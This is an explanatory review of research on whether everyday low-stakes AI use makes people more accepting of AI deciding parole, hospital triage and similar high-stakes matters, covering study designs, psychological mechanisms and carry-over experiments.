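# How routine low-stakes AI use affects public acceptance of delegating serious decisions to AI

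## What the question is and what would count as an answer

Many people now use artificial intelligence (AI) for small everyday tasks such as correcting text, planning trips and finding recipes. Governments, hospitals, banks and employers use or test AI for decisions about parole, medical treatment, credit and hiring. These decisions are high-stakes, meaning they have serious or hard-to-reverse effects on a person. Psychologists, political scientists and researchers in human-computer interaction have begun to ask whether everyday use of AI affects public opinion about using it for high-stakes decisions.

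Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant for two years to fix her emails and plan her holidays. A pollster then asks her whether an AI system should be allowed to decide which prisoners get parole, or which patient in a crowded emergency department sees a doctor first. She says yes, though she would have said no two years earlier. Using the assistant may have changed her mind, but so may several other things that happened in those two years.

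*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is a survey study of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. It opens with a similar figure, Maya, who approves a reply to her landlord and a cheaper flight with a tap but hesitates when the same agent offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay. Those decisions affect Maya herself, whereas parole and hospital priority mostly concern strangers, and a person who says yes to the pollster risks very little.

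The pollster's examples are realistic. Louisiana now uses a computerised risk score to rule thousands of prisoners out of parole hearings, ProPublica reported in 2025. According to Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, Michigan planned to start testing software-assisted security classification of prisoners on December 1, 2026. The classification affects how freely prisoners move and which programmes they can join. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. They recommend prospective trials at several hospitals before such systems are routinely used to prioritise patients.

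### Use, trust, acceptance and delegation

Four things get run together in talk about this subject, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

Use is a behaviour, such as the woman opening the assistant and pasting in her email, while trust is an attitude. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is a behaviour, and says that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, also discusses "reliance without trust", where people depend on a system in which they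 have little or no confidence. An employee whose firm has made an AI tool compulsory could easily be in that position. Figures on how many people use AI therefore don't measure how many trust it.

Acceptance is the judgement that it is all right to use AI for a given decision. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) measured it separately from use. They asked their 197 participants whether each proposed system should be developed and whether they would use it. The systems included an AI lawyer and an AI interviewer that determines who is eligible for government programmes. A person can answer yes to one question and no to the other without contradiction.

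Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, define acceptance differently, including a willingness to use, buy or try a technology. That definition works for a phone app but is a poor fit for parole, since hardly any citizen will ever operate a parole system. However, they asked respondents how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system", which is much closer to the judgement that matters here.

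Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision rather than asking it for advice and deciding oneself. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) draws the same distinction and calls the second case consultation. It counts even very small decisions as delegation, such as a programmer letting a suggested line of code stand. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) applies the term only to consequential decisions, but requires only that the person adopt the AI's answer with little checking, comparison or thought. By that definition, a patient who believes she only asked a chatbot for its opinion may have delegated the decision whether to see a doctor.

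Delegating the work is also different from delegating the decision. Wheeler and colleagues treat delegation as a mixture of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, which explains why a traveller can let an agent do everything involved in booking a flight and still make the decision herself, provided she checks the itinerary before approving it.

### Four levels of control

"Should AI be used in parole decisions?" is a poor survey question because a yes doesn't show how much control the respondent would give the AI. The Swiss survey by Baumann and colleagues instead offers respondents four levels of control, which the table applies to parole.

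| Level of control | Who decides | What it would mean for parole |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | A person, without any AI | The board reads the file, hears the prisoner and rules |
| AI-assisted human decision | A person, with advice from an AI system | The board sees a risk score and may disregard it |
| AI decision with human oversight | An AI system; a person always checks and intervenes if necessary | The system grants or refuses release; an official reviews each ruling |
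| AI only | An AI system, independently and automatically | The system grants or refuses release and nobody reviews it |

Delegation covers the last two rows. The important boundary is between AI assistance and AI decision, and it is easy to blur in both research and practice. For part of their analysis, Baumann and colleagues merge the two middle levels into one category of human-AI collaboration, which groups people who want AI to advise with people who want it to decide. In an office, an official with a long queue and a recommendation already on the screen may approve whatever comes up, so the AI in effect decides even though its role is formally assistance or the official's role is formally oversight. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this a rubber-stamp process.

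Real institutions also mix the levels. In 2018, Louisiana's parole board began using the risk score as one consideration among several, which is an AI-assisted human decision. Under a 2024 law, prisoners with a moderate or high score are refused parole without a hearing, which is close to AI only. Board members still decide the cases of prisoners with low scores.

### The habituation claim as a chain

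The idea that small delegations lead to large ones has looser and stricter forms. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI to human autonomy, argues for a loose one: people began by delegating low-stakes decisions, moved on to asking chatbots for medical and legal advice, and will hand over more and more decisions. But the paper links this growth to improvements in AI performance. If that is the whole cause, routine use doesn't explain why people delegate more.

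Habituation is the stricter claim. It means a change in acceptance that repeated routine use itself causes, as distinct from a change due to new information or better systems. For habituation to explain the woman's answer to the pollster, four things have to be true:

1. Routine use changed some attitude of hers.
2. The change reached high-stakes decisions.
3. The change lasted.
4. The use itself caused it.

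The attitude could be trust in the assistant, ease around AI, or a general opinion of what such systems can do. Use doesn't necessarily make it more favorable. If the assistant once booked her into the wrong city, she may be warier after two years of use than when she began.

Researchers use "carry-over" to mean the effect of experience in one task on beliefs or acceptance in another. Here the two tasks are very different. The woman's experience is with her own emails, while the pollster asks about other people's freedom. The software differs too. The state corrections department and university researchers built the Louisiana score to decide what classes or counselling a prisoner needed, and it draws on such facts as work history and age at first arrest. It has little in common with a writing assistant except that a pollster might call both "AI", so a respondent would be right to keep the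 two apart. Surveys can make that harder. Baumann and colleagues told respondents at the outset that "artificial intelligence" covers voice assistants and shopping recommendations as well as facial recognition, which gave everyone the same definition but also grouped everyday conveniences with a technology that can have serious consequences.

How long an attitude lasts matters because policy moves slowly. An attitude that a researcher records minutes after a task may be gone a week later. If a legislature cites public support for AI in the courts, that support should last at least until the system is running, and preferably past its first public failure.

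The claim requires all four conditions, so strong evidence for one does little to support it if another fails. For instance, proof that trust in AI carries over from correcting grammar to planning travel would not show whether it extends to parole decisions.

Habituation is also narrower than normalization, the process by which a whole society comes to see a practice as ordinary and therefore acceptable. Normalization could result from habituation in many individuals, but it could also happen without anyone changing their mind, if a new generation grows up never having known the alternative.

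### Rival explanations

People who liked the idea of AI from the start will have tried it early, used it often and told pollsters they accept it, so their enthusiasm explains both their use and their answers. This explanation is hard to rule out with a survey like that of Wheeler and colleagues, in which 289 American adults reported, at one sitting, whether they had already used AI for a task and how far they would like to automate it. If the two are correlated, use may have led people to want automation, or wanting automation may have led them to use AI, and a survey taken once cannot show which came first.

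Acceptance may also grow because the systems really improved. Someone who once got an AI travel plan full of closed hotels and a few years later gets one that works has good reason to think better of AI. That might even justify somewhat more confidence in AI for other tasks, depending on how much they resemble the first. Unlike someone who accepts AI only because it is familiar, she has learned something from evidence. She can say what she learned, and she ought to change her mind back if the evidence changes.

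News and politics also change opinion, both among people who have never used a chatbot and among those who use one daily. The Swiss survey ran in early 2022 and again in the summer of 2023, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in between. Baumann and colleagues document that Swiss news coverage of AI tripled during the boom and that parliamentary business on AI rose sharply. Any change in acceptance over those months could be due as much to news coverage as to use. Politics can also affect acceptance more indirectly. Louisiana's governor campaigned against early release, and a voter who agreed with him might welcome the risk score because it keeps people in prison, without having any opinion about AI.

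Finally, people may have had no choice. Companies have added AI to products that customers already owned, often, as Baumann and colleagues point out, without considering what users wanted. Usage figures don't distinguish people who like a feature from those who never found out how to turn it off. People may also have no choice about the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, where this is harder to excuse. ProPublica describes Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old man who learned by letter two months before his hearing that his score had made him ineligible for parole. Nobody had asked him to accept the system. When an institution imposes a system and the public doesn't object, people may be resigned to it or unaware that it exists.

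### Which studies can rule out what

Experiments are the best way to deal with the problem of keen adopters. If researchers randomly assign who uses an AI tool, both groups will contain similar numbers of enthusiasts and sceptics and will be exposed to the same news. Researchers can also keep the system from improving, as Biswas and colleagues did with a simulated AI whose accuracy they fixed in advance for each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. But participants still learn how accurate the AI is during the experiment, so isolating habituation in the strict sense would require another group who learn the accuracy without using the tool. Most experiments are also short, so they provide weak evidence about whether a change lasts.

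Repeated cross-sectional surveys, in which a new sample answers the same questions each time, can show whether acceptance in a country has risen or fallen over the years. If acceptance fell while AI use spread, any habituation was too weak to outweigh other influences. These surveys cannot show which individuals changed their views. Comparing users with non-users in each wave is of limited help, because the users in a later wave include people who would have been non-users in an earlier one.

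A panel, which questions the same people several times, measures within-person change, so it controls for enthusiasm that stays constant in a person but not for enthusiasm that grows. If someone warms to AI in March and starts using it in April, surveys taken each January will make it look as if using AI changed their mind. Records of behaviour in deployed systems show what people do rather than what they say, but they reintroduce nearly every rival explanation because the product changes from month to month and dissatisfied users leave. Case studies are poor at measuring attitudes but good at showing who decided to introduce a system and whether the people affected had any say, which is the evidence needed to test the no-choice explanation.

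A randomized experiment could in principle settle most of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to a year of routine AI use or a year without it, keep the software unchanged, and ask both groups about parole at all four levels of control before the year, just after it and a long time after it. But the group without AI would have to avoid tools that now come with ordinary phones and office programs, and probably few people could do that for a year. The answer therefore has to come from weaker designs with different faults, and a finding deserves more weight when several of them produce it.

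### Why the cause matters for AI that follows public preferences

Some proposals would have AI systems take their direction from what the public wants or accepts. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether public preferences are a suitable alignment target, meaning what an AI system is meant to serve or conform to. The dispute becomes sharper if deploying AI changes those preferences. Suppose a developer releases a convenient assistant, and getting used to it makes people more accepting of AI in parole decisions. If a later system treats that acceptance as permission, the developer will have helped create the permission.

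Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a related loop in training data. Developers train language models on what people write and do, the models influence what people write and do next, and developers train later models on the result. They argue that filtering out machine-written text does not break this loop, because the models have already influenced the people whose behaviour the data record. It may also be impossible to survey what the public would accept without AI's influence, because there may be no uninfluenced people left to ask. How serious this is depends on why the woman said yes. If AI became more reliable and she noticed, a system that follows her preference is following her judgement. If she had only got used to AI, her answer is much weaker evidence about whether an AI system should decide parole.

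## Why routine use might, or might not, change later acceptance

Psychologists and political scientists developed most of the relevant theories long before chatbots existed, through research on nonsense words, roadside signs and unemployment news. Nobody designed these theories to explain opinions about parole algorithms, and some fit that use better than others. Several imply that two years with an email assistant would make the woman from the pollster's example more accepting of AI in parole decisions. Others imply that it would make her warier or would not change her opinion.

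### Repetition and liking

The mere exposure effect, the tendency to like a thing more simply because one has met it often, comes closest to habituation in the strict sense. In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1965) proposed that repeated exposure alone is enough to improve an attitude. He defined mere exposure as a condition that just makes a thing accessible to perception, so the person need not use it, enjoy it or learn anything about it.

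To test this, Zajonc used invented words, so that nobody could already have an opinion about them. In an experiment published in 1968, 72 people saw and pronounced seven-letter "Turkish" words, each on a card for about two seconds. They saw some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. They then guessed how good or bad each word's meaning was, including two words they had never seen. Zajonc rotated the words between frequencies so that no word had an advantage, and all twelve got better ratings when people had seen them more often. The ratings might have improved because practice made the words easier to say, so he repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. The effect appeared for all but one of them.

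Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures. If someone has already met a thing *n* times, the gain from *k* more meetings is

gain = *b* × log((*n* + *k*) / *n*)

where *b* is a constant. Going from one meeting to two therefore adds as much as going from 365 to 730. For a woman who opens her assistant once a day, the whole second year of use adds only as much liking as the second session did. Zajonc used this reasoning to explain why two other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, which people had perhaps met a thousand times before the experiment began. For AI, it implies that most of the change comes in the first weeks. A study that follows established daily users should find almost none.

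Later work suggested that the effect was more conditional. Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, pooled twenty years of experiments and found that its size varied with the type and complexity of the stimulus, the length of each exposure, the person's age and the delay before rating, among other things. Liking can also fall again after many repetitions. Kail and Freeman (1973), in *Sequence redundancy, rating dimensions, and the exposure effect*, found no significant differences in preference in one experiment with nonsense syllables, and in another the result depended on which rating scale people used. Findings about liking therefore may not extend to acceptance, because finding an assistant pleasant is very different from judging that AI may decide who leaves prison.

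Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that repeated exposure increases liking partly by making a thing stand out from its surroundings. People in their experiments liked items they had seen nine times more when other items appeared less often, while the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. If this holds outside the laboratory, AI may gain little from familiarity once it is in every product and no longer stands out. Exposure also made evaluations more extreme. When a person already dislikes something, this effect works against the increase in liking, so years of exposure might make a mild supporter of AI keener but leave a sceptic's view roughly unchanged.

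A harder problem is that the woman has seen her assistant hundreds of times and has never seen a parole score. Mere exposure gives her a reason to like the assistant, but it affects her view of parole scores only if she thinks of both as "AI" and her liking for one extends to the other. That is a separate assumption, which experiments on carry-over between tasks have to test. Her exposure also isn't "mere", because each session has a result, such as a better email or ten wasted minutes. Zajonc saw the same difficulty in research on contact between racial groups, where changes attributed to "contact" might have come from cooperation or prolonged social interaction.

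### Learning from results

Suppose that she does learn from those sessions. She starts with an estimate of how often AI gets travel plans right and another, much vaguer, of how often it would get parole decisions right. Good travel plans raise the first estimate. How far they should raise the second depends on how closely she thinks the two go together. If her beliefs about both follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the rule is

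change in parole estimate = *r* × (*s*<sub>parole</sub> / *s*<sub>travel</sub>) × change in travel estimate

where *r* is the correlation she expects between performance in the two tasks and each *s* measures how unsure she was about that task to begin with. Say she expected seven good travel plans in ten and now expects nine. If she was equally unsure about both tasks and puts *r* at 0.2, her parole estimate should rise by four percentage points. If she thinks the tasks have nothing in common, it should not move at all.

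People therefore learn from routine use only when the results differ from what they expected. Someone who expected nine in ten trip plans to be good, and found that nine in ten were, has no reason to change her mind, however many trips she planned, though mere exposure could still make her fonder of the assistant. Even when people raise their estimate of how often AI is right, they may not accept its use in serious decisions. Someone who requires AI to be right 95 percent of the time before it decides parole would still say no if her estimate rose from 60 to 64 percent, and a yes-or-no survey would miss the change.

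In one respect, everyday use gives people unusually good evidence about AI, because they can check the results. Someone who uses AI to book a hotel finds out whether the booking worked when she arrives. When parole is refused, the prisoner stays inside, so no one finds out what he would have done on release. People can therefore learn from results most easily in the tasks where least is at stake, and anyone who applies that experience to parole has to rely on the similarity between the two tasks.

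Bad results lower acceptance by the same rule. A fault can affect a user's view of other systems more than a success does if it reveals how a system works. When an assistant invents a train that doesn't exist and describes it as confidently as the real ones, the user learns that fluent writing is no sign of accuracy. She then has good reason to worry about a similar program that summarises prisoners' files, but she has learned little about Louisiana's risk score, which is a different kind of software. Experienced users should therefore become choosier, accepting AI for some decisions and rejecting it for others. A single survey question about "AI" in general would average those answers and might show no change.

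### Small requests, larger requests

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser presented the hypothesis that people who agree to an easy request become more inclined to agree to a harder one, which became known as the foot-in-the-door technique (Dolinski, 2009). In their best-known experiment, someone asked California residents to display a small sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, someone else asked them to put a large, ugly sign in their front yard. Most of those who had agreed to the small sign also agreed to the large one, compared with fewer than one in five of those who received only the second request.

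Nobody has obtained an effect of that size again. In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon pooled the research and found a correlation of 0.17 between getting the small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half the people asked agree to the large request, that correlation means a gap of about 17 percentage points between those who got the small request first and those who didn't. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication of the original procedure in two countries. The procedure worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and by 2013 the effect was insignificant in both.

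The pooled results also don't fit AI use well. The technique needed a prosocial topic, such as road safety, and routine tasks like fixing an email rarely have one. A pollster also asks only for an opinion. The technique fits Maya's case much better, since her agent booked her flight and then offered to adjust her medication. Foot-in-the-door may explain why a user hands over more of her own affairs without explaining why a citizen would approve of AI handling other people's. One finding does favour carry-over. Dillard and colleagues found that the effect didn't depend on the delay between the requests, so agreeing to a small request could influence later decisions for longer than a few minutes.

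The usual explanation is self-perception theory, in which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do. The woman notices that she lets AI handle her letters every day, concludes that she must be comfortable with AI, and answers the pollster on that basis. According to a restriction quoted in Greenwald (1975), people do this only so far as their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Self-perception is therefore most likely to affect the many people who have probably never thought about AI in parole decisions, and it should have little effect on someone whose brother is in prison.

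Rewards also weaken the inference. If someone uses a free tool that saves her an hour a day, an observer can conclude that she likes saving time without supposing she has any principles about AI. The observer doesn't have to suppose that an employee has such principles either if her firm requires her to use the tool. Dillard and colleagues found that incentives attached to the first request made a difference, but they didn't find the link with effort that self-perception theory predicts, and they called the theory seriously flawed as an account of the technique. Dolinski also reports a result that he considers a serious challenge to the theory.

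According to *Dissonance and self-perception*, self-perception theory describes behaviour that fits a person's existing attitudes, while cognitive dissonance theory describes behaviour that conflicts with them. Dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, and one way to relieve it is to change the beliefs. Someone who disapproves of AI but relies on it daily might therefore become less critical, unless she can tell herself that her job left her no choice. Greenwald doubts that experiments can decisively separate the two theories, but notes that reminding people of their original attitude should increase change through dissonance and reduce change through self-perception. A panel study's first questionnaire gives people that reminder, so it could weaken the effect that the researchers hope to measure.

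Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, concludes that a small first request affects later agreement through several processes at once, some of which reduce it. One is reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) followed a small request with a second one, made by either the same person or a different one, immediately or two days later. The small request made people more likely to agree to the second, except when the same person made both requests with no delay. In that case, people were less likely to agree than those who had never received the small request.

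An app that follows each accepted suggestion with an offer to take over something bigger is much like that pushy requester. A government that introduces AI years later should provoke less of this resistance, because it is a different requester and a long time has passed. People may still resist if they feel that the government is forcing the system on them. Reactance depends on pressure, so users could feel it even toward an excellent assistant that they cannot turn off.

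### Existing practices and common practices

Mere exposure, learning and self-perception all require the woman to use something, or at least see it. Other findings concern what people believe about the world around them. Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall reported in 2009 that people treat the mere existence of something as evidence that it is good, which they called the existence bias. *Status Quo Institution Bias* quotes their summary of four studies. In the first two, people rated an existing state of affairs above an alternative. In the third, imagining an event made people think it more likely, which made them rate it more favorably. In the fourth, people found a shape more attractive when the researchers described it as more common.

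The longer a practice has existed, the greater this advantage becomes. *Longer is Better*, from the University of Arkansas, quotes Eidelman's team as warning that a long history "may confer legitimacy on otherwise undesirable practices, such as torture". Christian Crandall and colleagues tested this with torture. According to *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), a psychologist's blog post, people viewed torture more favorably when told that American soldiers had long used it than when told that it was new to the War on Terror. This is the most relevant of the founding experiments because it concerns a grave harm to other people, and a claim about history was enough to change opinion.

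For AI, the existence bias implies that personal use hardly matters. If a retired man has never opened a chatbot but knows that his state scores prisoners by computer, his acceptance should shift as much as that of a heavy user who knows the same. The effect should also be largely limited to the practice that already exists. Widespread AI travel planning makes AI travel planning seem right, but AI parole decisions would come to seem right only if a parole system actually used AI or people widely believed that one soon would. Routine use contributes to this normalization only indirectly, by making AI in general look common.

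The bias also begins to favor a system once an institution adopts it. Blanchar, Eidelman and colleagues (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, pooled seven of their own studies with 535 participants and found that people set a higher standard of justification for change, by about 0.69 of a standard deviation. Where human boards still decide parole, anyone who wants to replace them with a scoring system has to meet that higher standard. Once a state has installed the system, the standard applies to whoever wants to remove it. Acceptance should then rise in a particular domain after deployment there, regardless of any change in the use of writing assistants.

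Not everybody responds this way. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) argues that both biases depend on how strongly a person resists change. It reports a reanalysis of earlier data in which the Americans who favored a long-standing practice were those who identified as more Republican. A population average could hide a large effect in one group.

Acceptance of AI may differ more by generation than by political party. In *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, Smiley and Fisher (2022) ran four studies with 2,454 adults. Participants rated an unfamiliar technology more favorably when told it dated from before they were born. For real technologies, people's age at the time of the invention strongly predicted their attitude toward it. If AI follows this pattern, national acceptance could rise simply because younger generations replace older ones. To tell whether habituation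 contributed to a rising trend in repeated cross-sectional surveys, researchers would need to compare people born in the same years.

People also infer what people should do from what is common. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho told children aged 4 to 13, and adults, about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who ate different berries. Children disapproved of a Hibble who ate Glerk berries, though this harmed nobody, and the disapproval declined with age. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports the tendency in China as well, with some differences. Tworek and Cimpian trace such inferences partly to how people explain patterns. When people are asked why roses are given on Valentine's Day, they tend to mention the beauty of roses and overlook history or marketing, which makes the custom seem right. Somebody might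 likewise assume that a bank uses AI because it judges borrowers well, when the bank mainly wanted to cut costs. The berry experiments are weaker evidence about voters, because the tendency was strongest in young children and the choice of berries had no moral importance.

### Lost skills and lost alternatives

Acceptance depends partly on how AI compares with doing the task oneself, and routine use can make people worse at the task. Someone who stops writing her own letters gets slower and worse at writing them. After some years she may prefer the assistant's draft because it is better than her own, even if the assistant hasn't improved and she doesn't especially like it.

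A citizen's own loss of skill has no bearing on parole, because she never decided parole cases. Lost skill matters there only if the institution loses it. Suppose a parole board adopts a score, dismisses the staff who used to prepare files, and stops training new members to conduct hearings. A few years later, returning to human decisions would mean long delays and board members with little experience of judging character. A citizen who opposed the score at first could reasonably accept it now without changing her standards, because the human alternative has got worse.

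Survey researchers could easily mistake the loss of a human alternative for habituation, since acceptance rises with repeated use in both cases. They can distinguish the two by asking whether people would prefer the AI score or a well-staffed human board. People who have got used to AI should still favor the score, while those who accept it only because they have lost the alternative should prefer the board. This loss is also the most durable of the mechanisms that raise acceptance, because restoring a trained workforce takes years and money. Case studies of how AI has spread within institutions could show whether they really follow this path.

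### Experience that stays where it is

Political scientists have long known that people don't readily draw political conclusions from their own lives. Someone who loses a job may blame the boss or bad luck and never connect it with the government's record. Political scientists say that people "morselize" their experience, meaning they treat each event as separate. *Contextualizing Personal Experience* (Mutz, 1994) combined a national survey with data on media content from the end of President Reagan's second term. Exposure to unemployment news appeared to strengthen the effect of personal experience on people's ratings of the president. Heavy coverage also made people more likely to generalise from their own situation to unemployment in the country as a whole.

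If people need help from the news to turn losing a job into a political opinion, they should need much more help to turn planning a holiday with AI into one, because unemployment is at least already a political issue. Mutz's findings therefore suggest that routine use usually has no effect on opinion about AI in parole, but has some effect when journalists or politicians explicitly connect everyday assistants with public decisions. A study that found an effect only during heavy coverage would fit this account, though the coverage might also have changed opinion directly.

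Moral objections could also keep routine use from changing acceptance. A person may believe that only a human should take away someone's liberty, because only a human can be held accountable for it. Neither a lower error rate nor a long record of good travel plans from AI would answer that objection. Psychologists use the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade for any benefit. Someone with such a value might still let AI advise a parole board, so researchers should see her resistance begin when AI goes from advising to deciding.

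It is unclear how many people hold the objection in this absolute form. The blog post on torture also reports an experiment its author ran with students, in which participants who read that torture had helped to locate Osama bin Laden viewed it more favorably than those who read that it hadn't. Few practices attract stronger moral objections than torture, yet average opinion still depended on whether participants read that it had worked. Some individuals may have been immovable, but researchers should test whether better performance changes people's answers before treating a principled objection to AI as fixed.

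### Predictions that can separate the mechanisms

Two studies could both find that acceptance rose but support different mechanisms. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers need to know whether users had good or bad results, whether they had a choice about using AI, and whether acceptance also rose among non-users. If average acceptance doesn't change, this could be because people keep their everyday experience with AI separate from their political views, or because good results persuaded some users while faults put off as many others.

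The table shows what each mechanism implies for acceptance of AI in high-stakes decisions. These implications are inferred from research on other subjects, and those about durability are the least certain.

| Mechanism | Direction | Where the change should appear | Does it need good experience? | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Slightly up, mostly early in use | The familiar product; parole only if people group both as "AI" | No | Uncertain; little further growth in heavy users |
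| Learning from good performance | Up, if results beat expectations | Tasks the person thinks are similar | Yes | Until contrary evidence arrives |
| Familiarity that reveals faults | Down | Systems that seem to share the fault | No; it needs bad experience | Until people see that the fault is gone |
| Small request, then a larger one | Slightly up | Further requests to the same person | No | Little dependence on delay |
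| Self-perception | Up | Questions on which the person has no firm view | No, but use must be voluntary | Until the person forms a firm view |
| Existence and longevity biases | Down before deployment, up after it | The domain where a system already operates, among users and non-users alike | No | Grows as the system gets older |
| Lost skills and alternatives | Up, perhaps reluctantly | Domains where human capacity has shrunk | No | Long; ends if human capacity returns |
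| Experience kept apart from politics | No change | Everyday tasks only | No; good and bad experience both stay there | Until news or politics makes the connection |
| Moral objection | No change from a low level | AI decisions, more than AI advice | No; good results don't help | Stable |
| Reactance | Down | Products and decisions that people feel others have forced on them | No; a good product can provoke it | Should fade if people regain a choice |

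## Experiments on whether trust in AI carries over between tasks

Experimenters can measure how closely people link two AI tasks by giving them experience with one and asking what they expect of the other. Most of these experiments measure trust or beliefs about accuracy rather than acceptance of delegation, but they can still help show whether attitudes formed in routine use carry over to other decisions at all.

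### One assistant, three tasks

In the most direct test, Biswas and colleagues recruited 240 American adults online and gave each of them three ten-question blocks in random order, all with the same simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning a one-day trip and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. On each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, for a total of 7,200 choices, and they could earn a small bonus for doing well. They then saw the correct answer alongside the AI's and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

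To judge whether people learned as much as they should have, the researchers compared them with a Bayesian learner, someone who changes her beliefs exactly as far as probability theory requires. Their version, the Beta-Binomial model, treats a belief as a tally of imagined past successes and failures. Suppose a woman thinks the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. One more right answer makes eight out of eleven, or 73 percent. A wrong answer makes seven out of eleven, or 64 percent. In general,

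change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (*n* + *t*)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the size of the imagined tally, and *t* is the number of answers she has really seen, including the latest. The larger *n* is, the more slowly she changes her mind.

The researchers calculated *n* by asking people, before each block, what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and what they would believe if it was wrong, so the benchmark reflects how far each person said they would move. People moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark (0.52 in the main analysis, 0.47 to 0.49 in others). In the example, a right answer would raise the woman's estimate by 1.4 points instead of 2.7. If people learn this slowly outside the laboratory, their opinion of an assistant will lag behind its real performance, whether it is getting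 better or worse.

Biswas and colleagues then compared people's beliefs at the end of one block with their expectations at the start of the next. If two participants' confidence in the AI differed by 10 points at the end of a block, it differed by 3 to 4 points at the start of the next, depending on the statistical model. The researchers consider a complete reset rational, and conclude that people reset only partially.

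That standard seems too strict. The same assistant did all three tasks, and a person who has just watched it miss obvious grammatical errors has some reason to doubt its travel plans. Carrying over a third of a belief is a mistake only if people overestimate how closely the tasks are related. The carryover did mislead people in this experiment, because the assistant always did better on the next task for anyone who started with grammar, but they had no way of knowing that.

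### How much carries over

The figure of 3 to 4 points comes from comparing different people, so much of it may reflect the keen adopters who complicate survey research. Someone who is optimistic about AI will probably give high estimates before and after every task, so her answers will be linked even if she learned nothing from one task about another. In this sample, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation predicted a starting belief 8.4 points higher. But when the researchers checked whether personal traits explained the carry-over, they controlled only for AI literacy and how much people enjoy thinking, and not for general trust.

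When an analysis in the paper's appendix compares each person only with themselves, the link shrinks to 0.4 points for every 10 and is no longer statistically significant. This method probably underestimates the link, because each person makes only two transitions between tasks and their belief after the second task partly depends on their belief before it. Even so, the drop from 3 or 4 points to 0.4 suggests that much of the original link reflects stable differences between people.

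The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. Chance decided whether people did the assistant's worst task or its best one just before travel planning, so both groups should have contained about as many optimists. Each 10 points of additional accuracy in the previous task raised people's starting belief in the next one by 0.9 points. People who had just seen the assistant get 90 percent right therefore started about 5 points higher than those who had seen it get 30 percent right. Experience in one task did affect expectations in another, but the effect was small for such a large difference in accuracy. If the two groups' beliefs about the previous task had differed by 30 points, for instance, a little under 2 points of every 10 would have carried over.

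Suppose an assistant corrects a woman's letters so well that her estimate of its accuracy at that task rises by 30 points. At the headline rate, her initial estimate of its accuracy at planning travel would rise by 9 to 12 points. If the same rate applied again, her initial estimate for a third task would rise by about 3 to 5 points. That last step is an assumption, because Biswas and colleagues estimated a single rate between neighbouring tasks and did not measure how much of a belief about the first task carried over to the third.

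| Carry-over for every 10 points | Rise in the second task | Rise in the third task, if the rate holds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points (upper headline figure) | 12 points | 4.8 points |
| 3 points (lower headline figure) | 9 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.4 points (each person compared with herself) | 1.2 points | Less than 0.1 points |

The same assistant does the third task here only a few minutes later, so trust probably carries over to a parole score at a lower rate.

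Changes in behaviour are smaller still. People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about a fifth. For someone with a 50 percent chance of delegating, that is a rise to between 54 and 55 percent. A carried-over gain of 3 points would raise it only to about 51 percent. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those who were 10 points more confident in their own ability had about 14 percent lower odds of delegating. For parole, the equivalent of this self-confidence would be confidence in the human board, which a grammar test can't measure.

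### Failures that spread to other systems

Opinions may also carry over from one AI system to another, which researchers have studied mainly through failures. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants on mistakes by AI in government. In one, some participants read a news story, based on a real case in Arkansas, about an algorithm that cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Others read the same story with a human official in place of the algorithm. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to get disability benefits wrong in Kentucky, and the second group rated another official. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the official. The gap was about the same in a sample matched to the American population, and among people who worked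 or had trained in technology.

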